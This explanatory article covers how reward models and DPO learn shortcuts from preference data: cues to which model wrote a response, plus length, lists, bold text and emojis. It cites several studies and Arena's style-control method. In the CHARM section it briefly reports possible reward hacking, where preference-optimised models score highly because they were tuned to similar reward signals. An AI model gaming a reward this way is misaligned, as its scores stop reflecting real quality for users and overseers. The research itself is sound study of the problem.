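The flag is 1 if A wrote the response and 0 if B did, and training sets the weights a and b. Start with a = 0, so that quality has no effect on the score. A's response then scores b and B's scores 0, and the predicted chance that A wins is σ(b) in every pair. If A actually wins a share p of the pairs, the average loss is

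loss = −p × log σ(b) − (1 − p) × log σ(−b)

The loss is lowest when the predicted chance equals the actual share, σ(b) = p, which gives

b = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Share of pairs A wins (p) | Best score gap from the flag alone | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| 1 | no limit | approaches 0 |

At p = 0.9, the flag alone removes more than half of the loss and ranks 90% of pairs correctly, although the reward model has learned nothing about quality. The Orca DPO pairs fall in two rows of the table because p depends on how they are labeled. Intel's rule gives p = 1, while Argilla's judge gives p = 0.77 when ties are excluded, and that lower value would support a reward gap of only 1.2.

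At p = 1 there is no best value of b, because every increase lowers the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) proves that, for logistic losses in general, the weights grow without limit if some weighted sum of the features classifies every training example correctly. The growth is slow because a gap of 4.6 already brings the loss on a pair down to 0.01, and in practice training eventually stops.

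DPO has the same problem. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), it can be under-regularised and converge on deterministic answers. With β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 4.6 means that training has multiplied the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by e^46, or about 10^20. Over a few hundred tokens, this takes only a modest change in the probability of each.

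Both responses in a same-model pair have the same flag, so it cancels. The predicted chance is 50% and the loss is 0.69 for any value of b. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, more generally, pairwise data can identify only features that change the reward difference within a pair. Same-model pairs therefore can't correct the flag directly. If they made up 80% of a dataset and A won 90% of the remaining pairs, the reward gap that minimizes the loss using the flag alone would still be 2.2.

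In a real reward model, the source cue is more like a graded measure of how much a text resembles A's writing than an on-off flag. Two responses from the same model can differ slightly on that measure, and a policy can learn to score higher on it during training.

### What happens when the model can also judge quality

A reward model relies less on the flag when it can judge quality. If the labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula with quality as the only input, and the reward model measured quality exactly, the best value of b would be zero, no matter how often A won. The flag gains weight when the labels favour a source for reasons other than quality or when the reward model judges quality imperfectly.

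Suppose that A's response is better in 90% of pairs and every label is correct. Suppose also that the reward model can identify the better response from the text 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. The text evidence then contributes ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, to the score gap between the two responses, while the source flag contributes ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Even when the text evidence favours B, A's response scores about 0.8 higher, so the reward model prefers A in every pair.

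On this data, the reward model is right to follow the source-model flag over its reading of quality. Even when the reading favours B, A's response is better 69% of the time. The reading would have to be right more than 90% of the time before following it over the flag would improve accuracy. But the flag can't distinguish two responses from the same model, and on those pairs the reward model's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%.

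### Why the cue is learned early

Each training step on a pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to both the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' features and the probability the model still gives to the rejected response being preferred. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives this for DPO. That probability is the pair's weight, and it starts at ½.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that every pair starts DPO with the same weight, whatever its quality gap. Pairs with a wide quality gap dominate when their features differ more and in a consistent direction. At p = 0.9, the flag difference is +1 in nine pairs out of ten and −1 in the other, so the updates add up to a strong push toward A. Quality differences vary more from pair to pair. One response wins by getting a date right and another by putting the steps in a sensible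 order, and these differences may push the weights in unrelated directions.

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026), DPO converged faster and produced larger reward margins on 5,000 pairs with large score gaps than on 5,000 close pairs. The model trained on the large-gap pairs also did better on a chat benchmark, so fast learning isn't by itself a sign of a shortcut.

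Once the reward model has learned the flag, it gets a weaker training signal for learning anything else. At b = 2.2, the weight on pairs that A wins has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, while the weight on pairs that B wins has risen to 0.9. The average weight is 0.18, and half of the remaining signal comes from the 10% of pairs that B wins. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the same effect in ordinary classifiers, where examples that a quickly learned feature already explains contribute little to learning other features. At p = 1, no pairs contradict the flag, so the signal shrinks on every pair.

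Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training can favor a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples with a feature that always matched the label, a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 noise features. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the perfect feature's, which made it easier to learn. In the first training step, the shortcut's weight moved eight times as far as the perfect feature's.

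The classifier reached 100% accuracy on its training data but less than 40% on test data where the shortcut was usually wrong. It had used the shortcut for most examples and the noise to memorise the exceptions, although the perfect feature alone could have brought the loss to zero.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). In its experiments, even networks with a single hidden layer relied too much on the more available feature. Source cues tend to be highly available, since word counts alone identify a model fairly well. They are also highly predictive when the stronger model's response is labelled as preferred over the weaker model's.

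Reward models trained on preference data learn in a similar order. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on up to 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. Very early in training, a model was right on 82% of pairs where the chosen answer was longer, but on only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy on the first group then stayed about level, and most of the later improvement was on the second. These pairs test a length cue, but a source cue that agrees with most labels should behave the same way.

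### Why more pairs of the same kind don't help

The best flag weight depends on p, not on the number of pairs. At p = 0.9, the estimated gap would be 2.2, with a standard error of about 0.33 for 100 pairs and about 0.03 for 10,000 pairs, so more data would make the estimate more precise without removing the shortcut.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove a similar result for individual style cues. They consider datasets in which one fixed model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. For a cue that is either present or absent, such as bold text, the accuracy of guessing the label from that cue alone is

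accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of chosen responses with the cue − share of rejected responses with it|

If the first model uses bold in 80% of its answers and the second in 20%, bold text alone predicts the label 80% of the time, regardless of the dataset's size.

A reward model can also use a cue that doesn't differ between the source models on average. If the first model uses more headers in mathematics answers and the second uses more in code, the difference may cancel over the whole dataset. But the reward model also receives the prompt, so it can score headers higher in one subject and lower in the other.

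One test of this used grade-school math problems and a simple classifier that saw 11 formatting features but not length. The classifier's score was the chance that it ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 83% on a pair of Olmo 2 models whose answers were similar in length, and 100% on another pair picked as an extreme case.

DPO also ranked its training pairs correctly about 27% more often on two-model data than on many-model data labelled by an AI judge. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the classifier results, because the datasets also had different labelling rules and a judge's choices may be harder to predict.

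Drawing each pair from a larger pool of models weakens the cue, because the model that uses more bold text is no longer always on the chosen side. But it doesn't remove cues that the stronger models share. If they all tend to write longer answers, for example, length still predicts the label.

Human labels have this problem too. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models annotators who have limited attention and a habitual leaning, for example toward a familiar format. If that leaning gives each response a fixed bonus, the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels perfectly with a reward equal to scaled quality plus the bonus, so the fit shows no sign of error. Xing proves that comparisons alone, no matter how many, generally can't separate the true reward from such leanings.

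Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence against a pessimistic reading. Their models relied less on length and markdown as the data and the models grew, although their predictions remained more closely tied to style than the human labels were. The StackExchange data contains many pairs where the shorter answer won, and a model can lower its loss on those only by learning something other than length. Stronger-over-weaker data has no pairs in which the weaker model wins, so adding more of it doesn't push a model to learn anything beyond which model wrote the response.

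### The two channels

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues give a more general account in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. They study DPO on log-linear policies, where the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of its features plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The implicit reward is then also a weighted sum, like the one with the flag, and its features are again either core, which they call causal, or spurious.

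Take one feature of each kind. Let Δc and Δs be the chosen response's value minus the rejected response's value on the causal and the spurious feature. The result depends on five averages over the training pairs:

- μ_c and μ_s, the averages of Δc and Δs
- Σ_cc and Σ_ss, the averages of their squares
- Σ_sc, the average of Δs × Δc

When the gaps between implicit rewards are small, training settles where the spurious feature's contribution to the gap, per unit of Δs, is

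2 × (Σ_cc × μ_s − Σ_sc × μ_c) / (Σ_cc × Σ_ss − Σ_sc²)

Mean spurious bias occurs when μ_s ≠ 0, meaning that chosen responses have more of the spurious feature on average. The flag produces this bias. At p = 0.9, μ_s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and if quality plays no part in the labels, the formula gives a contribution of 1.6. Style cues, such as "Great question!" or numbered lists in a commercial model's answers, also produce it whenever the model that usually wins uses them more often. For a fixed pair of models, μ_s for such a cue is the difference between the two shares in Curci and colleagues' formula.

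Causal-spurious correlation leakage occurs when Σ_sc ≠ 0, meaning that the spurious difference is correlated with the quality difference, so training puts some of the weight meant for quality on the cue. This can happen even if the mean spurious difference, μ_s, is zero. For instance, chosen and rejected responses may have the same average length, while the chosen response is longer in pairs it wins by a wide margin and shorter in close ones. Balancing the averages would not prevent this leakage.

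The leaked weight can also be negative. Suppose A and B each win half of the pairs, but A wins by 1.5 units of quality and B by 0.5. Then μ_s = 0, and by the formula the flag contributes −1, a penalty on A's writing. Quality alone would produce a much larger reward gap in A's wins than in B's, and the penalty evens out the two gaps.

The two channels can also cancel. Suppose A wins 90% of pairs, and the chosen response is always better by exactly one unit of quality. Both channels are active, but their effects are equal and opposite, so the flag gets no weight. Moya and colleagues treat exact cancellation as a rare special case and conclude that spurious features generally gain some weight. But exact cancellation also occurs when measurable quality fully explains the labels, so their conclusion matters most when labels are noisy or quality is hard to measure, both of which are common in preference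 data.

Weight on spurious features does harm only when those features stop tracking quality as they did in training. Moya and colleagues split the resulting error into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from the change in the spurious features and remains even with unlimited data from the same source, so they propose adding tie pairs to the data.

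### How far the analysis carries

The theory assumes that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal ones fixed never changes people's preferences. That holds for a hidden regularity in punctuation but is doubtful for formatting, which some readers like. The theory also assumes that features divide cleanly into causal and spurious, and that they are fixed, whereas a large network learns its own features during training.

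The formula also assumes that the gaps in implicit reward are small. Moya and colleagues put the approximation's error in the predicted probability below 0.02 for gaps up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps up to 2. The flag example at p = 0.9 is outside that range, so the formula gives 1.6 instead of the exact 2.2. At p = 1 it gives 2, but the exact value is infinite. For heavily one-sided data, the formula gives the right direction but understates the size of the effect.

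Moya and colleagues also ran experiments outside these assumptions. They trained a small neural network on features that a random nonlinear function had mixed together, so that no input was purely causal or purely spurious. The network still relied on the spurious features. When they reversed the spurious correlation, its accuracy was about 25%, half the accuracy of random guessing, and more training data didn't raise it.

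They then trained a language model with DPO to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined the better hotel, while features such as lobby size and number of employees were only correlated with it. Accuracy was 92% on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant features no longer predicted the answer, and 64% when they favored the worse hotel. The model had also learned a good deal about quality, since 64% is still above chance.

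This supports the mechanism in a real language model, but the researchers had added the features to the data themselves. None of these experiments used pairs from different source models, whose cues are subtler and more mixed up with quality.

### How the cue relates to quality

What a source cue does to a reward model, and whether removing it would help, depends on its relation to quality.

Some cues are unrelated to quality. If models A and B write equally good answers but the labels favour A, because of a fixed rule or an annotator's habit, any weight on A's style is an error, and removing the cue would lose no information about quality.

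A cue can also be correlated with quality without contributing to it. If A is usually better, its stock phrases are a sign of a good answer, just as the flag was for the reward model that judged quality correctly 80% of the time. The phrases improve predictions for new pairs of answers from A and B, but they mislead when a weak model picks them up without the knowledge behind them. Whether the source is a good enough label for quality depends on how large and reliable A's lead is.

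In other cases the cue is partly what makes the answer good, like the numbered steps and some of the extra length in the cast-iron pan answer, so removing it also lowers quality. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments on two methods of reducing a reward model's reliance on length, one of which balanced the lengths in the training data. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

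Real datasets mix all three relations, often within a single response. In the pan answer, the list helps and "Great question!" adds nothing, but both are equally good evidence that the commercial model wrote it. If that model's answers always win, a reward model can't learn from the labels to treat the two differently.

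## Do trained reward models favour particular source models?

Trained reward models favour some source models, though the size of the effect depends on the dataset and how researchers measure it. It is harder to show that a reward model responds to one particular source rather than to a style several sources share.

### Many source models or one

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two sets of human preferences, one with many source models and one with a single source.

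For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to hold live conversations with language models, mostly about values and controversial subjects. In the first turn, a participant rated up to four answers on a scale from 1 to 100, each from a different model in a pool of 21. The highest-rated model then wrote both answers in every later turn, so PRISM contains cross-model pairs from first turns and same-model pairs from later ones. The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings.

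The other dataset is Meta's Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025) designed it after finding that a large pool of source models gives less variety than it seems to. They asked 15,000 people to choose between answers that expressed different values, such as religious or secular ones, and put the same prompts to 21 models. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one that expressed traditional values. Asking for all four answers in one request, with an instruction to represent diverse values, raised that share to 60%. Community Alignment uses this method with a single open model, Llama-3.3-70B.

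PRISM's 21 models differ more in style than in the values they express, so a reward model can easily learn which model wrote a response. In Community Alignment, the source model can't predict the label.

### Measuring what a reward model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorisation, which compares how well a reward model handles a pair it trained on with how well it would have handled the same pair unseen:

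memorisation = average P(chosen wins) when the pair is in the training data − average P(chosen wins) when it is held out

If reward models trained on a pair give the chosen response a 90% chance of being preferred on average, and those not trained on it give 40%, the pair's memorisation score is 0.5. If the averages are 95% and 90%, the score is only 0.05, because the reward model could have got the pair right from the other examples.

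Estimating this takes many training runs, so Verhoeven and colleagues trained a reward model on each of 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and held out of the other five. They kept each participant's pairs together so that no reward model was tested on people whose preferences it had trained on. They built the reward models on the one-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2.

They then trained a small neural network to predict these scores from features of each pair, including the source models, the gap between the participant's ratings, the length and complexity of the answers, and behaviours such as refusing a request. They used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into contributions from each feature. The table shows the average size of the four largest contributions for PRISM, on the same scale as the prediction.

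| Group of features | Pairs in the training data | Held-out pairs | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source models of the two responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap in the participant's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Refusal, compliance and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

The source models made the largest contribution in all three columns, although the reward models never received the source models' names and could only infer them from the text. The reward models also ranked the 21 sources in nearly the same order as the participants did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.81 and 0.85.

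Reward models did worse than usual on pairs that went against this ranking, where a participant rejected an answer from a generally popular model. The drop was moderate on pairs they had trained on and much larger on pairs they hadn't. Puli and colleagues' linear classifier showed the same pattern on examples that went against its shortcut.

The source model's lead over other features is less clear by another of the paper's measures. When the small network received only the source models, it explained 27% of the variation in scores on training pairs, 12% on held-out pairs and 2% of the variation in memorisation. The rating gap alone explained 36%, 30% and 21%. So the source matters most in combination with other features, and knowing only the source models would help little in predicting which pairs a reward model had memorised.

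### What happens when both responses share a source

A reward model that relies on which model wrote each response should perform worse on pairs where the same model wrote both. Performance did fall substantially on PRISM's same-model pairs, especially on those in the training data.

But these pairs are also harder for other reasons. Kirk and colleagues report that answers from one model are more alike in style and content, and that participants gave them closer ratings. The pairs also all come from later turns in the conversation. The small network accounted for the rating gap and length, but not for how similar the two answers were in content. The drop could therefore come from the reward model losing its source cue or from the pairs being harder to judge.

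Community Alignment had no source cue to learn, but reward models did much worse on its held-out pairs from participants with no more than a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these participants did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they raised. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which Zhang and colleagues had aimed at people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised an artefact of how the data was collected. But the education group and the recruitment wave almost coincide, so a real difference in taste remains possible.

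The study's results are associations, so they don't establish that the source cue causes a reward model's choices. Each held-out estimate rests on only five training runs. In a smaller repeat with a three-billion-parameter model, the same groups of features ranked highest, but this provides little evidence about models with more than ten billion parameters.

The researchers trained for three epochs (passes through the data) to study memorisation, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. By the end of the third, it had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. A developer who stopped after one epoch would probably see less memorisation, but the reliance on source might remain, since the source models were also the strongest influence on unseen pairs.

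Verhoeven and colleagues say the source model carries little information about human preference in general. That seems too strong for PRISM, where participants liked some of the 21 models better than others, so the source is correlated with quality.

### Reward models against human ratings

A reward model is working as intended if it favours source models only as much as people do. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks for cases where reward models go beyond this. It collects the answers of 24 models to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, and averages the scores that each of five popular open reward models gave to each source. It then compares these averages with the source models' Chatbot Arena ratings.

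Overall, models with higher Arena ratings tended to get higher scores from all five reward models. The clearest exception was Gemma-2-9B-SimPO, a version of Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 trained with SimPO, a method related to DPO. Its Arena rating was 1216, below GPT-4o mini's 1273, yet some reward models scored it above models with much higher ratings.

Arena ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives an expected win rate:

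P(Gemma wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((1273 − 1216)/400)) ≈ 0.42

Human voters should therefore prefer the Gemma model's answer to GPT-4o mini's about 42% of the time. Zhu and colleagues calculated the win rate that each reward model's scores implied for the same two models, and defined a mismatch degree:

mismatch degree = |reward model's win rate − Arena win rate| / the larger of the Arena win rate and 1 minus it

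The reward model Skywork had a mismatch degree of 0.64. This corresponds to a win rate of about 79% for the Gemma model under Skywork, nearly twice its Arena win rate of 42%. The other four reward models had mismatch degrees from 0.16 to 0.55.

### Fitting an offset

CHARM corrects this by adding a constant offset to every score the over-valued model receives. It sets the offset so that the average predicted win rate matches the rate implied by the Arena ratings.

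If Skywork scored the Gemma model's answer above GPT-4o mini's by the same margin on every prompt, a 79% win rate would mean a margin of about 1.32, because σ(1.32) ≈ 0.79. Lowering the win rate to 42% would require a margin of about −0.33, so the offset would be −1.65. Real margins vary, and the fitted offset comes from a numerical search over all the prompts. Each pair is then relabelled using the offset. If the Gemma model's answer was ahead by 1.0, it is now behind by 0.65 and becomes the rejected response. If it was ahead by 3.0, it remains the chosen one.

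Zhu and colleagues made such pairs for 20,000 prompts and trained each reward model on them for one more epoch. As a control, they did the same with labels from the uncorrected scores. The main test was RM-Bench, in which reward models choose between answers that differ subtly in content and widely in style.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | RM-Bench Chat, before | RM-Bench Chat, after | Change in RM-Bench average |
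|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.64 | 68.7 | 73.9 | +1.6 |
| FsfairX | 0.55 | 62.5 | 64.5 | +0.8 |
| Mistral-RM | 0.53 | 60.8 | 63.2 | +0.5 |
| GRM | 0.51 | 63.6 | 66.2 | +1.1 |
| BTRM | 0.16 | 60.0 | 60.2 | −0.3 |

The gains are concentrated in chat. Skywork improved by 5.2 points there, but by only 0.4 in mathematics and 1.1 in code, and its safety score barely changed. The control raised its chat score by only 0.2 points, so the gain came from the new labels rather than the extra training. BTRM, which had the least to correct, gained almost nothing. Skywork's mismatch on the Gemma model fell from 0.64 to 0.03, and its win rates also moved closer to the Arena's for two models not used in the correction.

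The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. Zhu and colleagues used DPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on pairs that Skywork had scored, then tested how well it followed explicit instructions. On the strictest measure, the model scored 56.8% before DPO, 56.2% after training with the original scores and 57.7% with the corrected ones. These differences are small and come from one training run each, so they are weak evidence that the correction helps.

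The size of the correction also depends on when the developer looks up the ratings. The two models' ratings later rose to 1278 and 1316, which puts the Gemma model's expected win rate at about 45%. With these ratings, Skywork's gain on chat was 3.8 points instead of 5.2.

### A source, or a style that many sources share?

Zhu and colleagues call their finding model preference bias. But a reward model could over-value one source's answers either because it recognises the source or because those answers have more of some feature that it scores too highly in any text.

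Their own results favour the shared feature. On the same test, Skywork's mismatch degree was 0.16 for the ordinary Gemma-2-9B and 0.64 for the version further trained with SimPO. The two models have the same developer, size and base, so whatever the reward model over-valued came mostly from the additional preference training.

The pattern extends beyond Gemma. Zhu and colleagues scored answers from all 228 models in AlpacaEval and looked at the 60 that each reward model ranked highest. Most had about seven billion parameters, and many had gone through preference optimisation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that shared training methods or datasets explain the bias. If so, the bias may reflect reward hacking, since a model optimised for one reward model or preference dataset would also score highly with a reward model trained on similar data.

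Zhu and colleagues also sorted the prompts into six categories, and Skywork's mismatch ranged from 0.32 for mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 for factual questions. A flat bonus for recognising a source should not vary so much. However, they compared every category with the same overall Arena rating, so some of the variation may arise because the Gemma model is better at some kinds of prompt than others.

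Zhu and colleagues looked for style cues in the training pairs. Before correction, emojis were 2.38 times as common in chosen responses as in rejected ones, and bold text was 1.25 times as common. After correction, the ratios were 0.61 and 0.87. These ratios describe the labels and don't directly measure what the reward model learned. If the Gemma model uses more emojis than GPT-4o mini, reducing its wins would automatically lower the emoji ratio. A better sign is that after training on the new labels, the scores Skywork gave on RM-Bench varied somewhat less between plain and heavily formatted answers.

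Arena ratings are also an imperfect standard, because visitors' votes reward style as well as content, which is why the Arena publishes separate rankings that control for style. The Gemma model's rating of 1216 already includes any boost from its presentation. Reward models favour it more than voters do, and matching their win rates to the Arena's can remove only that excess. The correction would not remove a preference for bold text that voters and reward models share.

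The votes themselves are also not a good substitute for the offset. When Zhu and colleagues trained Skywork directly on about 55,000 Arena votes, its RM-Bench average fell from 69.9 to 60.4, and its mismatch degree was still 0.46. They point out that few of the votes involve the over-valued model, so most provide no information about the error that needs correcting.

Reward models that give a verdict in words have the same weakness to varying degrees. Given 1,000 pairs of answers, one from the Gemma model and one from the much stronger DeepSeek-V3, a Skywork reward model of this kind chose the Gemma answer 662 times. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, chose the Gemma answer 213 times.

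### Scores that track a model's way of writing

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a reward model's scores rise as a text looks more typical of one particular source. It covers five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of the field. The researchers used ten open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to calculate how probable each of 4,800 responses by 24 models was. From each model's result for a text, they subtracted the median of the other nine. A high value means the text is unusually probable under, say, Qwen 2.5, and not just fluent in general. They then correlated these values with the reward models' scores.

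The reward models' scores correlated weakly with how typical a text was of a given source model. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, or roughly 1% of the variation in how a reward model ranks the responses, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to texts more typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Three of the four recent reward models gave lower scores to texts more typical of the older Llama 2 chat models, with correlations as low as −0.21.

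This design doesn't hold quality fixed. Text that is likely under a recent, capable model may be better than text that is likely under Llama 2, so some of the correlation could come from reward models correctly preferring higher-quality text. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen2.5-7B, because the newer Qwen3-8B had much smaller correlations with the same four reward models. The researchers also couldn't test models from OpenAI or Anthropic, because their word probabilities are not public, but these models wrote many of the chosen responses in open datasets. An average near 0.1 may therefore understate the effect for the sources that matter most.

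### Reward models and their own relatives

*RewardBench 2* (2025) controls for answer quality by comparing reward models with one another. The study trained 120 reward models from several starting models, including Llama, Qwen and Tülu, which is itself built on Llama. In one analysis, the reward models ranked eight models' answers to 977 prompts. If Qwen's answers are good, every reward model should rank them high, and any additional preference among reward models built on Qwen must come from something other than quality.

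Reward models ranked the answers of their own starting model, or of its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on Tülu's preference data also favoured Tülu's answers more than those trained on a different mixture did. That data includes answers from a Tülu model and was also used to train a later Tülu model with DPO. A reward model can therefore come to favour a source through both the labels and the language model it started as. How a developer pairs the responses affects only the labels.

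Fein and colleagues' figures on this point are less consistent. Two reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B favoured text typical of that model, with correlations of 0.11 and 0.19, but one built on Qwen3-0.6B gave slightly lower scores to text typical of its own starting model. Results are also mixed for ordinary language models used as judges. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that judges prefer text by language models in general but have no detectable preference for their own. It also cites a study of 20 judges in which eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

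A reward model's preference for familiar phrasing matters most when the policy and the reward model start from the same language model. Other researchers had noticed that such pairings give better results in RLHF, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this preference could be part of the reason. If so, the policy earns some of its reward for sounding like the reward model's base model, regardless of the quality of its answers.

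## How much do length, lists and markdown sway preferences when content is held fixed?

When two answers have the same content, people and reward models both tend to choose the one laid out as a list. When one answer is padded, people usually pick the shorter version, while reward models pick the longer one more often than not. To measure the effect of style, researchers can add style to the formula that turns votes into rankings, compare versions of an answer that differ only in style, or rewrite an answer to increase one feature and ask people and reward models to choose between the two versions. Each method measures something slightly different.

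### Style as an extra term in the vote count

Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes, which gives each model a strength. In 2024 the research group that then ran the site added style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values are the gaps between the two answers in length, lists, headers and bold text. The γ values are weights that all models share, and the fit estimates them together with the strengths. Each gap is a proportion, (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count), rescaled so that the weights are comparable. Before rescaling, the length gap is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens.

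Suppose visitors prefer A to B 60% of the time, or log-odds of about 0.41, and A's answers are one rescaled unit longer. The fitted weight for length is about 0.25. Subtracting it leaves 0.16, so the formula predicts that A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long.

| Features in the formula | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
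| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight. Lists seem to matter when the formula leaves length out, but their weight falls by almost three quarters once length is included, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

The change moved several models a long way in the August 2024 rankings:

| Model | All prompts, before → after | Hard prompts, before → after |
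|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Many models were tied or nearly tied, so a small change in strength could move a model many places in the ranking. GPT-4o mini's drop also suggests that style had raised its ordinary Arena rating, which CHARM used as its reference.

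The formula estimates a separate strength for each model, so the style weights come from votes in which a model's answer was longer or more heavily formatted than usual against that opponent. The effect of a habit that never varies is counted as part of the model's strength. If one model used bold text in every answer and no other model used any, the formula couldn't separate the effect of bold text from that of the model.

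AlpacaEval, an automated benchmark, had made a similar correction a few months earlier. It uses a GPT-4 judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge favored longer answers, so developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) fits a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the prompt, the model and the length difference, then uses it to estimate the win rate at equal length. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on variants of DPO, this raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena voters like longer answers too, so the improvement suggests that GPT-4's preference for length was stronger than theirs.

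### How Arena uses style control now

The site, now called Arena, still maintains a style-controlled ranking. When the user andreferretti reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was missing from the published data (*Text style control is out of sync*), a staff member added it by hand. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends the method to emoji counts and emotional tone, though Arena cautions that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers. The data-labelling company Scale AI adopted style control for a rival leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025).

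One set of style weights doesn't suit every kind of question. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site made the ordinary formula the default for its web-search ranking in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat.

In May 2026 Arena also began counting votes on pairs of answers that appear partway through a conversation. It found that voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier turns, and it added a term for each bias to the formula. The second bias suggests that source can affect human votes, perhaps because an answer in the same house style seems to fit the conversation better.

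### The same answer with and without formatting

A regression estimates the effect of style from answers that also differ in other ways. A controlled pair avoids this problem by using two versions of one answer that differ only in style, such as the cast-iron pan answer with and without its bold markers.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, built 200 such pairs for each of several formats. They collected answers from seven open models, kept those that used the format, and made a copy of each without it. The table shows how often each judge preferred the version with the format, with a tie counting as half a win.

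| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% |
| Skywork-Critic, which gives verdicts in words | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% |
| FsfairX, a Bradley-Terry reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% |
| ArmoRM, which scores several qualities separately | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Zephyr, through its implicit DPO reward | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% |

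Most of these judges strongly prefer bold text, but they disagree about emojis and exclamation marks. The training data explains some of the differences. FsfairX was trained on a mixture of 700,000 pairs, in which 0.49% of chosen responses and 0.61% of rejected ones contained emojis. Guessing the label from emojis alone would be right barely more than half the time, yet FsfairX preferred the version without emojis in about 85% of the controlled pairs.

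Zephyr doesn't fit this explanation. It was trained on UltraFeedback, where exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected responses, but its implicit reward favoured exclamation marks 72% of the time. Correlations with other features, or the language model it started from, may have mattered more than the average difference.

These win rates measure how often a format decides between two otherwise identical answers, not how much the format adds to the score. A reward model that added 0.01 to the score of every answer with bold text would choose bold in 100% of the controlled pairs, but would still reject it whenever the plain answer was better by 0.02. This is also how FsfairX could turn a tiny imbalance into a lopsided preference.

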